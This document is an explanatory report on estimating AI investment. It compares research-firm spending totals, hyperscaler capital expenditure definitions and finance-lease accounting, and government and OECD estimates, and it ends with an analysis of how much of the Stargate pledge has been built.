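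The last steps of the chain have a logical problem. Dubach first removes revenue that companies have not reported in filings or on earnings calls, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. That leaves $63 billion, of which Microsoft and Amazon account for $41 billion. Dubach then subtracts sales outside the US and sales that are not generative AI to arrive at Menlo's $37 billion. But Menlo's figure includes $12.5 billion that companies paid for access to models, much of it to labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and excludes spending on running models on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. It is therefore not a subset of the $63 billion. Dubach concedes that the match is partly coincidental, and it looks almost entirely so.

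A forecaster can still use the comparison to choose a total whose scope fits the question, but should not put the intermediate subtractions into a model as estimates of, say, the size of the consulting market.

### Estimates of economic impact

An economic-impact estimate measures AI's effect on output rather than starting from sales. In *Sizing the Prize* (2017), the accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world output in 2030. PwC simulated the world economy with the spread of AI and compared the result with a baseline that left out that boost. It attributed $6.6 trillion of the difference to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to consumers buying more as products improve. The total equals up to 14% of world output in that one year, but the usual wording, "by 2030", makes it easy to misread as a sum that builds up over many years.

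In 2023, McKinsey estimated that generative AI could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. It reached this range by examining 63 ways companies could use the technology and estimating what each would be worth if widely adopted, compared with doing the same work without generative AI. The range describes potential value and is not tied to a particular year.

Gartner estimates spending on AI, and McKinsey estimates the gains to customers. The two are easy to confuse because Gartner's totals for 2026 and 2027, $2.75 trillion and $4.05 trillion, both fall inside McKinsey's range. But spending and gains can move in opposite directions, because if models become much cheaper, customers may gain more from AI while paying vendors less.

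Mistaking PwC's figure for a market size distorts a forecast more. Growth from Gartner's $2.75 trillion in 2026 to PwC's $15.7 trillion in 2030 would be 55% a year, while Gartner's October forecast of $7.01 trillion for 2030 implies 26% a year. The higher rate would result from comparing a sales total with a simulated gain in output, and the simulation was run years before the current generation of models.

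### What the totals are good for

Research firms write mainly for companies that sell or buy technology. Fieselmann and colleagues, for example, address managers at technology vendors who are looking for growth in AI services. A phone maker planning next year's range needs the full price of phones with AI features, because it earns that price. A chip maker wants to know the value of chips and a server maker the value of servers, so one table containing both can serve both companies. Dubach defends Gartner on these grounds and blames the people who quote its total without stating its scope.

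This defence works well for the September 2025 table, where phones were visibly the largest category. It works less well for the January table, which no longer had separate lines for phones and PCs. The Next Platform's *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending* complained about the loss of detail. In May, Gartner mentioned that AI infrastructure includes devices, but most readers would take "infrastructure" to mean data centers. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner's July client edition forecasts $2.79 trillion of AI infrastructure spending in 2030, of which $904 billion is for devices, mostly bought by consumers.

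Individual line items are much more useful than the total for forecasting computing power. Gartner's November figure for AI servers in 2026 is $528 billion, about 19% of its AI total for the year. That figure still reflects higher memory prices, but it excludes phones, consulting projects and office software subscriptions.

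## Reading company capital expenditure

The largest buyers of those servers publish their own capex every quarter. Forecasters who use these reports don't depend on a research firm's choice of categories, and outside auditors check the annual accounts. But each company defines capex in its own way, and the total that executives announce to investors can differ by many billions of dollars from the figure in the audited accounts.

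### What each company counts

A company can buy its servers and buildings or lease them. Accountants treat a lease that lasts for most of an asset's life much like a purchase on credit, and call it a finance lease. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and the large US cloud companies leave it out of capex.

Companies treat finance leases differently in their capital expenditure figures. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft adds the full value of new finance leases to its cash purchases, along with equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta adds only the principal payments on its leases, the part of each payment that reduces the debt. Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. Amazon reports cash purchases minus what it receives from equipment sales and incentives.

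Suppose a company signs a 15-year finance lease on a data center worth $3 billion. Under Microsoft's definition, capex includes the full $3 billion in the quarter when the lease starts. Under Meta's, capex includes a small part of that amount each year for 15 years. Under Alphabet's, capex includes none of it.

### One year at Microsoft

Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026, which ended in June 2026, shows $115.9 billion of cash purchases, $24.6 billion of new finance leases and $3.1 billion of principal payments on leases. These figures are enough to calculate its capex under other companies' definitions.

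| Definition | Who uses it | Microsoft, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash purchases | Alphabet, Oracle | $115.9 billion |
| Cash purchases plus lease principal payments | Meta | $119.0 billion |
| Cash purchases plus new finance leases | Epoch AI | $140.6 billion |
| Cash purchases, new finance leases and unpaid equipment | Microsoft | $145.3 billion |

The last total is the sum of Microsoft's four quarterly announcements: $34.9 billion, reported by GeekWire, and $37.5 billion, $31.9 billion and $41 billion, from the company's earnings calls. It is 25% higher than the cash total. If the calls and the annual report count leases the same way, the $4.7 billion difference between the last two rows is equipment that Microsoft had received but not paid for.

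Growth rates also depend on the definition. Cash purchases grew 80% in fiscal 2026, but cash purchases plus new finance leases grew 65%. In fiscal 2025 the wider measure grew faster, by 52% against 45%. Over the two years, cash purchases grew 61% a year and the wider measure 58%, so the definition matters much less when fitting a trend than when quoting one year's growth.

Some spending falls outside all four totals. Microsoft reported a $22.2 billion increase in cash used for "other investing", primarily to help it obtain components, and none of that appears in its purchases of property and equipment. At the end of June, it had also signed $329.1 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet started. That is more than two years of capex at the fiscal 2026 rate. The leases begin between fiscal 2027 and 2033, and only those that qualify as finance leases will count toward Microsoft's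 capex.

Joint ventures have a similar effect. Fitzgerald describes two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion in total. Meta will fund 20% of that and lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029, so the other investors' $33 billion will pay for Meta's capacity without appearing in its capex now.

Capex totals also depend on which 12 months they cover. Microsoft's capex was $145.3 billion for fiscal 2026, but the company expects about $170 billion for calendar 2026, and a news story could call either one "2026 capex". Oracle's fiscal year ends in May. The financial data company FactSet (2026) put cash capex at more than $690 billion for the fiscal 2026 years of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together run from June 2025 to December 2026. It put the same companies' guidance for calendar 2026 at close to $800 billion, including finance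 leases and customers' prepayments. When spending grows 70% a year, moving a 12-month window forward by six months raises the total by about 30%.

### Building a comparable series

Epoch AI calculated capital expenditure for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from their filings with the US securities regulator, rather than using the companies' own totals. The filings contain machine-readable tags, so a program can extract the same item from each company's accounts. For each quarter, Epoch AI added the cash paid for property and equipment to the value of assets obtained through new finance leases.

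Meta does not tag new finance leases, so Epoch AI inferred them from changes in the gross value of its leased assets. For Oracle, it estimated them by combining the balance of leased assets with the amount written off during the period. Before 2024, Alphabet described its lease costs as not material, and Epoch AI had no figures for them. Some filings give only year-to-date amounts, which Epoch AI converted to quarterly amounts by subtraction. It matched each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most, so September to November 2025 became the fourth quarter of 2025.

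Epoch AI then fitted an exponential trend to the 11 quarters from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. This amounts to drawing the best straight line through the logarithm of capex:

ln(capex) = *a* + *b* × years, and yearly growth = *e*^*b* − 1

The result was growth of 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. At 72%, capex doubles about every 15 months.

The interval is narrow because the quarterly figures lie close to the trend line. It reflects only their scatter around that line, not possible error in the lease estimates or the chance that growth will slow. Over three years, growth at the low end of the interval would multiply capex by 4.6 and growth at the high end by 5.6, but the full range of plausible outcomes is wider. The series also excludes operating leases, so Epoch AI notes that it understates total investment in capacity.

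A later Epoch AI study of the same companies counts only cash purchases, because it compares cash going out with cash coming in. A finance lease commits a company to years of payments but takes little cash when it begins, so including its full value would overstate the immediate strain on cash. Cash capex grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, almost the same rate as the wider measure over a slightly different period. Cash from operations grew about 23% a year.

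Extending both trends, Epoch AI calculated that capex would overtake operating cash flow for the group around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, according to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash on capex than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's trends had Alphabet reaching that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, so both reached it sooner than projected. Once capex exceeds operating cash flow, companies can keep raising it only by using savings, borrowing or selling shares, which makes simply extending the 72% trend harder to defend.

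### Guidance, consensus and outlays

Guidance, consensus and outlays measure different things, even for the same year. Fitzgerald's figures, in billions of dollars, show that the four largest spenders changed their guidance for 2026 considerably between January and October.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
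| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Sum | 630–660 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The figures in the Microsoft row do not all count the same things. In January the company gave no full-year figure, so the $140 billion is Fitzgerald's estimate. In April Microsoft told investors to expect roughly $190 billion, of which about $25 billion came from higher component prices. In July it lowered the figure to $175 billion, but Microsoft (2026) said its investment plans had not changed. The figure fell because the company had lengthened the estimated life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, which turned many future finance leases into operating leases.

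Microsoft's reported capex will be about $15 billion lower because of how accountants classify leases, even though the company will occupy the same buildings and pay the same rent. A lease generally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and many companies set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease meets that threshold if the asset has a 15-year life, but it covers only 60% of a 25-year life.

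Fortune (2026) explained that Microsoft's actual spending would stay the same. The headline of The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) could easily suggest that spending would fall, although the article mentions the accounting change. A forecaster who compares Microsoft's April and July figures without correcting for that change would wrongly record an 8% cut in spending.

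The $5 billion reduction in October, by contrast, was a real delay, and Microsoft expects the late capacity in the first half of 2027, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Because Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease on the day it starts, a delay of a few weeks can move a large amount from one year to the next.

Comparing guidance with outlays requires the same care. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending from January to September at over $515 billion. Subtracting Alphabet's $132 billion, Meta's $86 billion and Microsoft's $118 billion leaves about $179 billion for Amazon. To finish the year at its guidance of $220 billion, Amazon would need to spend only about $41 billion in the fourth quarter, roughly half the $78.7 billion Fitzgerald gives for the third quarter.

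A sudden cut of that size is unlikely, since Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. The better explanation is that Fitzgerald's figures for Amazon include finance leases, while Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending. If Amazon repeats its third-quarter pace and the other three companies meet their guidance, Fitzgerald's measure will end the year at about $760–780 billion, roughly $40 billion above the sum of the guidance. A reader could then mistake the difference in definitions for unexpected spending.

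The analyst consensus adds less information than its precision suggests. FactSet notes that analysts have repeatedly raised their estimates in line with company guidance, so a rise in the consensus in the weeks after an earnings call mostly reflects what the companies said. The consensus is most useful for later years such as 2027, for which the four companies have so far offered only phrases such as "increase significantly", though analysts' estimates have tended to be too low.

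### From hyperscaler capex to AI investment

Goldman Sachs reached its $1 trillion worldwide total by adjusting the $794 billion consensus for US hyperscalers. Its economists, in a report by Joseph Briggs, made five changes:

1. They added projected capex for other US companies in the bank's groups of AI-related stocks, and press reports of capex at important private companies.
2. They added projections for AI-exposed companies outside the US.
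3. They subtracted the hyperscalers' 2022 capex, on the assumption that nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. For non-US and less exposed companies they also counted only spending above the 2022 level, but they counted all capex by the private companies as AI.
4. They removed finance leases where they could, because the owner of a leased building or server may already have reported it as capex.
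5. They divided the result between countries, using the locations of announced projects.

The bank does not give an amount for each step, but the totals imply a minimum for the added companies. The $1 trillion total is $206 billion above the consensus, so the added companies must contribute that much plus whatever the economists subtracted. FactSet puts the five hyperscalers' capex at $95 billion in fiscal 2020. If their 2022 spending was at least as high, the added companies account for at least $300 billion, or three tenths of the total. The evidence for this share is the weakest, since press reports of private companies' spending are not backed by audited accounts.

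The division between countries also depends on assumptions, because the economists had project locations mainly for US hyperscalers. They assumed that most other companies follow the same pattern, and that the investment of large Chinese and Korean companies happens outside the US. This puts $581 billion, or 58% of the world total, in the US. Companies may finish announced projects at different speeds in different countries. An error of five percentage points in the US share would change the US figure by $50 billion.

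Goldman Sachs checked the estimate in two other ways. The first compared the actual and forecast gross profits of listed companies that supply the AI buildout with what analysts had projected in 2022. The second traced the rise in AI investment through official US statistics, then used trade data and the usual relationship between US imports and investment to estimate spending elsewhere. Both gave about $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the US in 2026. Their totals for the period since 2022 agreed less closely, and the $1.8 trillion figure is an average.

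Profits, customs records and capex come from different sources, so their agreement is good evidence about the amount of money but weaker evidence about how much of it is for AI. The profit and customs checks, like the capex method, measure a rise since about 2022. If ordinary cloud spending has grown in the same years, all three methods could include some of that growth.

### How much of capex is AI

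No hyperscaler publishes the AI share of its capex. Epoch AI notes this and relies on the companies' statements that AI is driving the growth. But the companies also give other reasons for their spending. Amazon attributed its plan to spend about $200 billion in 2026 to AI, chips, robotics and satellites. Meta attributed its growth in capex to its AI laboratory and its "core business". Microsoft listed the replacement of old servers and networking equipment among the uses of its new hardware.

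Amazon is the best test of Goldman Sachs's assumption, because Fitzgerald separates the capex of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, from that of the rest of the company. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS spent $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion total. His growth rates imply that a year earlier AWS spent about $25 billion of $36 billion. So spending outside AWS rose from about $11 billion to $28 billion, which accounts for roughly 40% of Amazon's total increase.

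Some of that money may still have paid for AI, and Fitzgerald's figures are not fully consistent, since he puts the AWS share at over 73% but the two amounts give 65%. Even so, a rise of this size outside the cloud division makes it hard to assume that nearly all of Amazon's spending growth is for AI. Spending inside AWS isn't all for AI either, since customers also rent its servers for ordinary databases and websites.

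A simple calculation shows how far the assumption could be wrong. If *B* is the hyperscalers' non-AI capex in 2022 and it has grown at a rate *g* each year since, then

AI share in 2026 = (794 − *B* × (1 + *g*)⁴) ÷ 794

Goldman Sachs's method sets *g* to zero. The bank does not state *B*, so the table uses two illustrative values.

| Yearly growth of non-AI capex | AI share if *B* is $100 billion | AI share if *B* is $150 billion |
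|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 81% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% |
| 20% | 74% | 61% |

The true share could also be higher than the top row, because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI and companies may have cut ordinary projects since then to make room for it. If ordinary spending grew 10% a year, the hyperscalers' AI investment would be $46–70 billion lower than with the fixed baseline. That difference is about 5–7% of Goldman Sachs's $1 trillion, which is small compared with the several-fold differences between headline figures.

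Subtracting a baseline has a larger effect on growth rates. Suppose total capex rises by Epoch AI's 72% in a year, from $400 billion to $688 billion, and ordinary spending is $100 billion in both years. AI capex then rises from $300 billion to $588 billion, or 96%. If ordinary spending had grown 20% instead, AI capex would have risen 89%. A forecaster who multiplies Goldman Sachs's AI total by the growth rate of all capex will therefore probably underestimate next year's AI investment if total capex stays on trend.

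## How governments and international bodies estimate AI investment

Like the hyperscalers, governments do not publish the AI share of investment. National accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product (GDP), sort investment by type of asset, so a server that trains language models goes into the same line as an office laptop. Public budgets have a similar gap. Warso and Keseru (*From Frameworks to Factories*, 2026) tried to trace the EU's spending on AI and found no consistent method of tagging it. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has no separate budget line for AI.

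In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new standard for national accounts that includes AI for the first time, as part of computer software. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says in *Investment* that there will not be data from enough countries for a comparison before about 2030. Even then, the AI category will exclude servers, which will still be counted as computer hardware.

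Researchers estimate AI investment from the bottom up or from the top down. For a bottom-up estimate, they search project records for those that involve AI and add up the budgets. The result depends on which records they search and what they count as AI. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, estimated that €10 billion of EU money went to AI projects between 2014 and 2020. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counted about €1.1 billion for 2014–2017 and planned €1.5 billion for 2018–2020, which together make about a quarter of Eticas's total. The Commission's figures cover one research programme, while Eticas collected data from several EU funding sources.

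### The OECD and Commission method

Top-down estimates start from a country's total spending on something and multiply it by an assumed AI share. The most ambitious is by Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, a paper by OECD and Commission staff. They took ten kinds of spending, mostly from official statistics, and multiplied each by an "AI intensity coefficient":

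AI investment = sum of (total spending on each item × AI coefficient for that item)

| Category | What it includes | Source of the AI share | EU, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Pay of IT specialists and university teachers, staff training | Places on AI-related courses, AI degree programmes, patents | €105.3 billion |
| Data and equipment | Computers, software, databases, telecoms equipment | AI patents as a share of IT patents | €95.4 billion |
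| Research and development | All research spending that counts as investment | Average of AI's shares of patents and of scientific publications | €33.4 billion |
| Other intangible assets | Organisation of companies, brands, product design | AI patents as a share of all patents | €22.9 billion |
| Total | | | €257 billion |

Research in Germany shows how the calculation works. AI accounted for 2.5% of German patents and 15.1% of German scientific publications, which average 8.8%. The paper's estimate of €10.8 billion for German AI research therefore implies total research investment of about €123 billion:

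€123 billion × 8.8% = €10.8 billion

The two measures behind the average give very different results. German AI research would come to about €3 billion using patents alone and about €18.5 billion using publications alone. Patents probably miss a lot, because companies keep many AI methods secret or release them openly instead of patenting them. Publications may exaggerate the share, because academics can publish a paper on AI far more cheaply than a company can develop a product.

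The published range of €220 to €294 billion does not reflect this disagreement. Fonteneau and colleagues obtained it by multiplying each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries. AI's share of all patents averages 3.1%, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying 3.1% by 1.023 gives less than 3.2%, so the test barely changes a share that varies widely between countries. A second test, which replaced some of the patent shares with averages of two measures, lowered the EU total by only 6%, but it lowered France's by 17% and raised Romania's by 77%.

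Some of the country figures are implausible. Lithuania had 133% as many AI patents as IT patents, because the researchers identified the two groups by different rules. Its estimated AI investment in software and databases is therefore about €1.7 billion, more than its total such investment of about €1.3 billion. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so their estimated investment in AI software is zero.

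The estimates also depend on the totals that the coefficients multiply. France appears to invest three times as much as Germany in AI software, €18.9 billion against €6.1 billion, almost entirely because total software investment is about €91 billion in the French accounts and €30 billion in the German ones. Fonteneau and colleagues attribute the gap to France's AI startups, but the AI coefficient is almost the same in both countries, 20.7% in France and 20.5% in Germany.

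Using patents as a substitute for purchases also distorts the trend. The estimate for data and equipment fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Fonteneau and colleagues attribute the fall largely to a lower share of AI patents, so a forecaster who read this decline as a drop in purchases of AI equipment would be wrong.

### Why an earlier estimate was so much smaller

The Commission's research centre used the same two-step approach a few years earlier. In *AI Watch*, Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU invested €12.7–16 billion in AI in 2020. The OECD paper's total for 2023 is at least 16 times as large.

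Growth explains only a small part of the jump. The growth rates in the OECD paper imply that research, software, computers and telecoms equipment already came to about €70 billion in 2019. Evas and colleagues' figures imply €10.6–12.5 billion for that year, and that includes wages and every other category. The main cause is the AI shares:

| Average AI share across EU countries | Evas and colleagues, high scenario | Fonteneau and colleagues |
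|---|---|---|
| AI patents among IT patents | 1.31% | 27.9% |
| AI specialists among IT specialists | 1.05% | 15.6% |
| AI patents among all patents | 1.36% | 3.1% |

Evas and colleagues used a single worldwide figure, 1.31%, for AI's share of IT patents, while Fonteneau and colleagues used a separate share for each country. Dividing each country's AI software figure in the second study by its patent share gives total EU software investment of roughly €310 billion. With the country shares, which average about 22% when weighted by spending, AI software comes to €67 billion. With the 1.31% share, it would be about €4 billion.

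The share of AI specialists has an even larger effect on the total, because pay for IT specialists is the biggest item, at €101 billion. Neither team had a count of AI specialists at work, so Fonteneau and colleagues divided the number of university places on courses with AI content by the number of IT specialists with degrees. The result for Germany is 24%, so the method counts almost a quarter of German IT specialists' pay as AI investment. Many students on those courses will do other work, and others have yet to graduate.

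Fonteneau and colleagues also count wages as investment, although national accounts treat most pay as a running cost. They include all pay for the AI share of IT staff, on the grounds that AI is immature and that using it builds lasting skills. This is reasonable for studying how AI spreads through an economy, but it makes the total a poor guide to computing power. Computer hardware accounts for only €15 billion, or 6% of the €257 billion, and some of that is ordinary computers.

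### The €20 billion target

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) estimated public and private investment in AI research and development at €4–5 billion in 2017. From that baseline, it set a target of at least €20 billion in total over the roughly three years to the end of 2020, then more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* compared the estimate of €257 billion with the annual target and concluded that the EU had "largely met" the target in 2023. If the two figures measured the same thing, the EU would have invested almost 13 times the target, and more in that one year than the €200 billion that the Commission announced in 2025 as a future goal.

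| What the estimate counts | Amount | Compared with €20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI investment in 2023, Fonteneau and colleagues | €257 billion | 12.9 times |
| AI research only in 2023, Fonteneau and colleagues | €33.4 billion | 1.7 times |
| All AI investment in 2020, Evas and colleagues | €12.7–16 billion | 64–80% |
| AI research only in 2020, Evas and colleagues | €4.8 billion | 24% |

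The research rows match the target most closely, but they lead to opposite conclusions. The last row is about the same as the Commission's starting point for 2017, which would mean almost no progress in three years. The Commission calculated that starting point by yet another method, assuming that AI made up about 13% of research spending on information technology. Nobody has published a series that uses the 2018 method throughout, so it is unclear whether the EU has met its target.

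The split between public and private money also needs care. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* attributes €188 billion of the total, or 73%, to the private sector and €69 billion to the public sector. Fonteneau and colleagues define the public sector as public administration, education and health, so a private hospital counts as public. About €48 billion of the €69 billion is pay for IT specialists in those sectors. The EU's own AI programmes are much smaller. Warso and Keseru report that the Commission planned to invest at least €1 billion a year through its two main programmes from 2021 to 2027.

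### AI in the US national accounts

US statisticians have no separate line for AI either, but American investment is large enough to show up in broader categories. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, traced where different transactions appear in GDP, which is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

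| Transaction | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A cloud company buys servers from a factory in Mexico | Investment, then subtracted as imports |
| OpenAI rents servers from Amazon to train a model | Investment, as research and development |
| A consumer pays for ChatGPT | Consumption |
| The Defense Department runs its models on Microsoft's cloud | Government spending |
| A foreign company rents servers in the US | Exports |
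| A car maker uses AI in its factory | No separate entry, because the cost is part of the price of the car |

If a cloud company pays $3 million for an imported rack of servers, investment and imports both rise by $3 million. The GDP formula adds investment and subtracts imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Imports are subtracted because GDP measures production inside the country, and workers elsewhere built the rack. The subtraction does not mean that imports harm the economy.

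In the first quarter of 2025, US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualised rate of 104%, the growth that would result if that quarter's pace lasted a year. Economists and journalists concluded that AI was driving the US economy. Jason Furman of Harvard attributed 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software. But imports of computers and parts grew even faster, at an annualised 236% in the first quarter. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, technology investment's contribution to first-quarter GDP growth fell from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third.

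These net figures may be somewhat too low. Nvidia designs its chips in the US and has them made in Asia, and the accounts may not fully record the resulting American income as exports. Statisticians may also misclassify some AI servers as parts that companies use up in production, which would leave them out of investment.

Subtracting imports makes sense when forecasting GDP but not computing power, since an imported server performs as many calculations as a domestic one. A better starting point for forecasting computing power is gross investment in computers and related equipment, excluding software, which is about three times the figure net of imports. This measure still includes ordinary computers, and it covers only equipment installed in the US, which has roughly half of the world's data center capacity. A hyperscaler's capex, by contrast, covers its data centers worldwide.

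### US federal research and contracts

US federal spending on AI is much smaller than corporate spending. The Commission's 2018 paper put US government investment in unclassified AI research at about €970 million in 2016. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field, later put federal agencies' AI research budget at $1.8 billion for fiscal 2023, also excluding classified work.

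Fonteneau and colleagues estimate €89.8 billion of AI research investment in the US in 2023 and assign 26% of it to the public sector. That is about €23 billion, more than ten times the federal budget figure. The larger estimate also includes state governments, universities and hospitals, and it applies an AI share to all their research, whether or not anyone labelled the projects as AI. The budget figure is a better measure of what the federal government has chosen to spend on AI.

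Federal contracts are another source of confusion because each has three different dollar figures. The potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every option, the obligation is the amount it has legally committed so far, and the outlay is what it later pays. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Brookings Institution, 2024) compares AI contracts in August 2022 with those a year later.

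| AI-related federal contracts | August 2022 | August 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.56 billion | Nearly 13-fold |
| Money obligated | $261 million | $675 million | 2.6-fold |

Obligations fell from 74% to 15% of the contracts' potential value. Most of the increase in potential value came from the Defense Department, which often signs contracts with high ceilings and then orders work in stages. In June 2025, for example, it announced an agreement with OpenAI that had a $200 million ceiling and obligated just under $2 million at signing.

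In their OECD paper, Fonteneau and colleagues describe the Brookings finding as a $4.6 billion rise in spending on AI research and development. The $4.6 billion is the total ceiling value of contracts of all kinds in 2023, rather than an increase in research spending. Obligations rose by $414 million, so a forecaster who followed the paper's wording would overstate their growth about 11-fold.

### Estimates of Chinese state spending

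China publishes much less detail, and the OECD paper leaves China for future work. The best-known estimate is a 2019 memo by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's researchers began with the Chinese finance ministry's figures for research spending and estimated the AI share from the government's research funding programmes. They concluded, with low to moderate confidence, that the state had spent a few billion dollars on civilian and military AI research in 2018. They were more confident in rejecting claims that it was spending tens of billions a year.

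Readers can easily miss how old the estimate is. Fonteneau and colleagues attribute it to "a 2023 blog post", but the memo in their reference list dates from 2019. A chart that placed the figure in 2023 would make Chinese state spending look flat over five years in which it probably grew a lot.

Newer figures are larger partly because they count different things. In 2025, Bank of America forecast that capital expenditure on AI in China would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, with the government providing up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion). That is at least ten times CSET's estimate for 2018. But the bank forecast spending on data centers and equipment, while CSET estimated past spending on research, so the ratio is not a growth rate.

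Government guidance funds, which use state money to attract private investors into chosen industries, make the total even harder to estimate. A local government may announce a fund of 10 billion yuan, contribute a fraction of it and hope that investors supply the rest. Counting the announced size as state spending includes private money that may never be raised, while counting only research budgets leaves out the government's contribution to the fund.

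## Separating public money from private pledges

National AI announcements in the US and Europe combine money from different payers, much as Chinese guidance funds do. A president or minister presents a single total, which many listeners take for government spending, although companies have promised most of the money. Examples from 2025 include $500 billion for Stargate in the US, €200 billion for InvestAI in the EU, and £31 billion of technology investment in the UK. A forecaster who treats these totals as public budgets will be wrong about who pays, and adding them to company capex would count some of the money twice.

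To sort an announced total, a forecaster needs to know who will pay each part and how firmly the payer is bound.

| Class | What puts an amount there | How to use it in a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Already planned | The payer had announced, budgeted or begun the project earlier | Leave it out of what the announcement adds |
| Budgeted public money | A legislature has approved it for stated years | Count it in those years |
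| Public loans and guarantees | A ministry or public bank has signed as lender or guarantor | Count the loan once and the guarantee not at all |
| State-owned and sovereign funds | A fund or company that a government owns puts up capital | Record which government owns it |
| Signed private contracts | A named buyer owes a named seller a stated sum | Count it if the buyer can raise the money |
| Private intentions | The payer "plans" or "intends" to spend, or will spend "up to" an amount | Give it little weight until contracts or construction appear |

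It is best to look for already planned spending first, because any of the other classes can include it. A signed contract may be two years old, and a "new" public fund may draw on a budget that a parliament approved long before.

Guarantees cause the most confusion. If a government guarantees a €1 billion bank loan, the bank supplies the €1 billion and the government pays only if the borrower defaults. If the chance of default is 5% and nothing is recovered, the expected public cost is €50 million. An announcement that added the guarantee to the loan would report €2 billion for a project that receives €1 billion.

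### Stargate

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described the four-year, $500 billion plan as an intention, though it said the new company would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Others soon used firmer wording. At the White House the same day, according to Just Security, President Trump said that the company "will invest $500 billion at least". Nine days later, S&P Global described the first $100 billion as a commitment in the headline *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025).

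OpenAI listed SoftBank, Oracle, MGX and itself as the initial equity funders, with SoftBank responsible for the finances, but did not give an amount for any of them. It mentioned no US public money. Fortune (2025) reported that the government would contribute executive orders to ensure the data centers had enough energy. The only state money at the launch came from MGX, an investment fund of the United Arab Emirates.

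Part of the plan also predated the announcement. BeBeez reports that OpenAI had hoped to build a $100 billion data center with Microsoft until talks collapsed in 2024. Construction of Stargate's first project began that year, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Oracle's founder Larry Ellison said at the White House that ten data centers were already under construction, Data Center Dynamics reported.

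| Class | What Stargate contains |
|---|---|
| Already planned | The first site, in Abilene, Texas, and possibly others under construction at the launch |
| Budgeted public money | None announced at the launch |
| Public loans and guarantees | None announced at the launch |
| State-owned and sovereign funds | MGX's share, with no amount given |
| Signed private contracts | None cited at the launch; later, Oracle's contract to supply OpenAI with infrastructure |
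| Private intentions | The rest of the $500 billion |

A year after its launch, the joint venture had no staff, according to Gardizy (2026) in *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* reports that the venture was not developing any data centers and that the three main partners were arguing over who was responsible for what.

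Construction went ahead anyway, under separate deals. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), updated in April, tracks seven US sites with more than 9 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity, all of it for OpenAI. Oracle will own the computing hardware at five of them and SoftBank at the other two. Forecasters would have been wrong to dismiss Stargate based on the joint venture alone, or to expect $100 billion of work to begin at once based on the speeches alone.

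In April, Epoch AI estimated that only 0.3 GW was running, all in Abilene. It had first estimated 0.6 GW but halved the figure after an Oracle post implied a lower one. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Abilene campus was nearly complete by November. The other large sites were much further behind. *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (Epoch AI, 2026) shows nothing online in Milam County, Texas, in July, and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (Epoch AI, 2026) shows a campus still under construction in September, with full capacity due at the end of 2028.

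Two cost estimates allow a rough comparison with the pledge. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Milam site, which has the same planned capacity as Abilene (1.2 GW), at $32.5 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, which would put Abilene at $49 billion. So by late 2026, with 22 of the 48 months gone, the finished part of Stargate was worth about 6–10% of the $500 billion. Including money already spent on half-built sites would raise that share, perhaps by a lot.

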